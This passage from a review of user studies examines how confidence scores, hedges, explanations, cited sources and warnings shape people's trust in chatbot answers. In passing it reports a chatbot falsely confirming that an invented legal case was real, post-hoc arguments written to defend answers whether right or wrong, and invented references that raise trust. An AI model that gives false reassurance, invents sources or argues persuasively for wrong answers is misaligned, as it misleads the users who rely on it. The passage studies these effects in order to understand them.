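Users may also misunderstand what a confidence score measures. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the response that was accurate, or how closely the response followed its source. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to check it herself.

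The same researchers, several of whom worked at Meta, then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot conversation about gardening, physics or a blood-pressure medicine. The chatbot's answer was right in some screenshots and wrong in others. Most participants saw a signal of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence in the answer. Others saw only source icons or no signal.

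People rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence signal at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and answers with a low-confidence signal at 3.62. Right and wrong answers in these groups also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so the signal affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small. The researchers found no sign that the signal's effect differed between right and wrong answers. They had assigned signals regardless of whether the answer was right, so the signals could not have helped anyone judge accuracy. The experiment therefore measures how persuasive the signals are, but not how useful an accurate signal would be.

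Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer affected their trust in the chatbot, while the answer's correctness had a very large effect. Trust fell slightly more after a high-confidence signal than after a low one. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious signals may therefore be preferable. Such signals may protect a chatbot's reputation, but attaching them to mostly right answers works much like the blanket warning in the first table. Participants also rated a conversation that somebody else had supposedly had, and made no decision based on it.

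### Marks on words and reasoning steps

A single score does not show which part of a long answer is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed signals help. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answers or search the web before choosing between two options.

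The first group saw no uncertainty signal. The second saw a bar with one score for the whole response. The third saw a diagram of the main claim with arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the words of the response shaded red, with darker shades for words the model had given a lower probability.

| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Accuracy of final answers |
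| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points | 65.7% |
| The whole response | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points | 64.6% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points | 64.8% |

Marking uncertain words in red raised overall agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%, which was statistically significant. Acceptance of right and wrong answers rose by about six points each, so accuracy did not improve. A blanket warning has the opposite effect, lowering acceptance of both. The increase may have occurred because language models give most words in a fluent sentence a high probability, so a response with only a few red words can look as though the rest has been checked. The researchers did not test this explanation.

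The single self-reported score did worst on the difference between right and wrong answers, and accuracy was also lower with it, but neither result was statistically significant. The experiment doesn't support the common practice of attaching one such score to a response.

The diagram of reasoning steps left agreement almost unchanged but reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it opened links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without a signal, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The size of the drop in link use is uncertain because a separate analysis in the paper gives much lower rates for the same group (12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones). These participants were also less confident in their own answers, averaging 3.96 on a five-point scale compared with 4.25.

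Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without leaving the page. This would help if the scores were reliable, but they came from the same model that wrote the answers, and the researchers deliberately kept its overconfident scores. Checking less did not measurably reduce accuracy, perhaps because searching did not help much with such hard questions.

The groups differed in more than the level of detail. The marks on words used token probabilities, while the other two signals used the model's stated confidence, and each signal had its own visual design. The researchers chose these differences deliberately to reflect how such signals work in practice. The experiment therefore compares three realistic designs and can't isolate the effect of detail.

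### Uncertainty in real conversations

In these experiments, people answer questions they didn't choose. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) instead examines how users reply to chatbots in ordinary use. It uses 489,283 pairs of a chatbot response and the user's next message, taken from two public collections. A language model classified the relevant replies as accepting the answer, checking it (for example, "What is your source?") or challenging it (for example, "The notice says Monday").

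Users checked or challenged 29% of the answers that made a checkable claim. When an answer contained a hedge, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. For example, if users checked 100 unhedged answers for every 1,000 they accepted, they would check about 110 hedged answers for every 1,000 they accepted. In technical help, the checking ratio was 8% higher for hedged answers, but the challenging ratio was 14% lower.

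These associations are small, and the hedges may not have caused them. Chatbots may hedge more on hard or disputed questions, where users would doubt the answer anyway. Biswas and Lin adjusted for the opening topic, the length of the response, the model and the position in the conversation, but such adjustments cannot capture how doubtful each answer was. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by showing the same answer with and without a hedge.

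The records also omit users who leave without replying, and a user who silently looks up the answer and then moves on is recorded as accepting it. Nobody established which answers were right, so more checking could mean better reliance or just more suspicion. Visible checking may not be useful, because the user is asking the same chatbot that made the claim. Schwartz's question about whether the Varghese case was real would have counted as checking, and ChatGPT's false reply reassured him.

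### Do explanations make wrong answers more convincing?

If reasons make people more likely to accept wrong answers, a speculative justification is worse than a bare guess. Palod and colleagues tested how reasons affect people who cannot easily verify an answer themselves. They gave high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each group had 25 participants.

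| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

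The one-sided argument is closest to a speculative justification. A second model wrote it after the answer was given, to defend that answer whether or not it was right. The argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points and of right answers by about 14. Participants also rated it the most helpful explanation of how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it.

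According to the paper's abstract, reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is correct. The table contradicts this for the full reasoning, since people accepted 54% of wrong answers whether or not they saw it. People also distinguished right from wrong answers as well with the full reasoning as with the two-sided arguments.

Each figure is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of up to about 14 points between two groups could easily be due to chance, even before accounting for each person making several judgements. The increases for right answers are around this size, and the changes for wrong answers are much smaller. The experiment therefore cannot establish whether one-sided arguments make wrong answers more convincing.

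Some evidence suggests that explanations often make people trust an AI's answer more, even when it is wrong. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations increased readers' confidence without helping them spot errors. According to Palod and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations increased agreement with an AI whether it was right or wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found the same for language models answering general-knowledge questions. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw a single response trusted it equally whether or not its explanation was faithful to how the model had reached its answer.

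A reason probably helps more when the reader can find fault with it. In the exam experiment, participants who found the full reasoning helpful accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. Those who found it unhelpful accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly, perhaps because they saw confusion in the reasoning. Readers would see no such warning sign in a fluent speculative justification, like the invented decisions in Mata.

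### Sources and visible disagreement

Sources let people check an answer against something outside it. Palod and colleagues report that in the 2025 experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when sources were provided or when the explanations contained inconsistencies. Warren and colleagues describe research in which people who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on an answer, though some overreliance remained.

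Citing a source can make people trust an answer more even if they never open the source. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites findings that people trust answers with references more even when the references are invented or irrelevant, and that this trust usually falls once they check. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 chatbot users, 95% reported verifying answers at least occasionally, but in the interviews some admitted they would skip the sources when in a hurry. An excerpt next to the claim would take less effort to check than a link, and most interviewees preferred designs with excerpts.

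Many answers appeal to a source without giving one the user can check. Biswas and Lin found wording that appealed to research, experts or reports in 32% of checkable answers, but a web address in only 1.3%. Their detector made mistakes, and the true figure for such wording is probably closer to 21%. The collections may also have lost some links. Even so, a user who is told only that "experts agree" can do little except believe it or ask the chatbot for more information.

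Visible disagreement can help because it shows the user where an answer might be wrong. In the exam experiment, people who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, on average, than when they saw the answer alone. No one-sided argument achieved both. The diagram in the medical experiment also included arguments against the main claim, but people who saw it were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw no signal. The arguments may have added less there because the medical participants could search the web, while the exam participants had no good way to check the answers. The medical diagram also gave each argument a score, and some people may have relied on the scores instead of thinking the question through.

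### Forced reflection and warnings

Designers can also use "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by requiring them to give their own first. Biswas and Lin summarise the evidence as showing that this may reduce overreliance but takes effort. An intervention should also leave people willing to accept correct answers. According to Palod and colleagues, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) compared several interventions for advice from language models and found that they reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. Warren and colleagues cite a similar result for highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer, where people accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. In both cases people seem to have become more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

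General warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes apply equally to every answer, so they cannot direct caution towards the wrong ones. Such a warning did reduce excessive trust in research that Villavicencio and colleagues cite. But knowing about errors in general doesn't necessarily change people's trust. When Ryser and colleagues surveyed users of language models, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, 82% already knew that the models can invent things. Asked how such errors had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant loss. Some of those whose trust did not change may already have been suitably sceptical, and 11% of participants described adjusting their trust to what was at stake.

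How long a warning keeps working is still unclear. Participants spent about six minutes on the task in Warren and colleagues' study, about nine in Li and Steyvers' and about 24 in Villavicencio and colleagues'. Sessions this short can measure a first reaction, but not whether people stop noticing a hedge they see every day.
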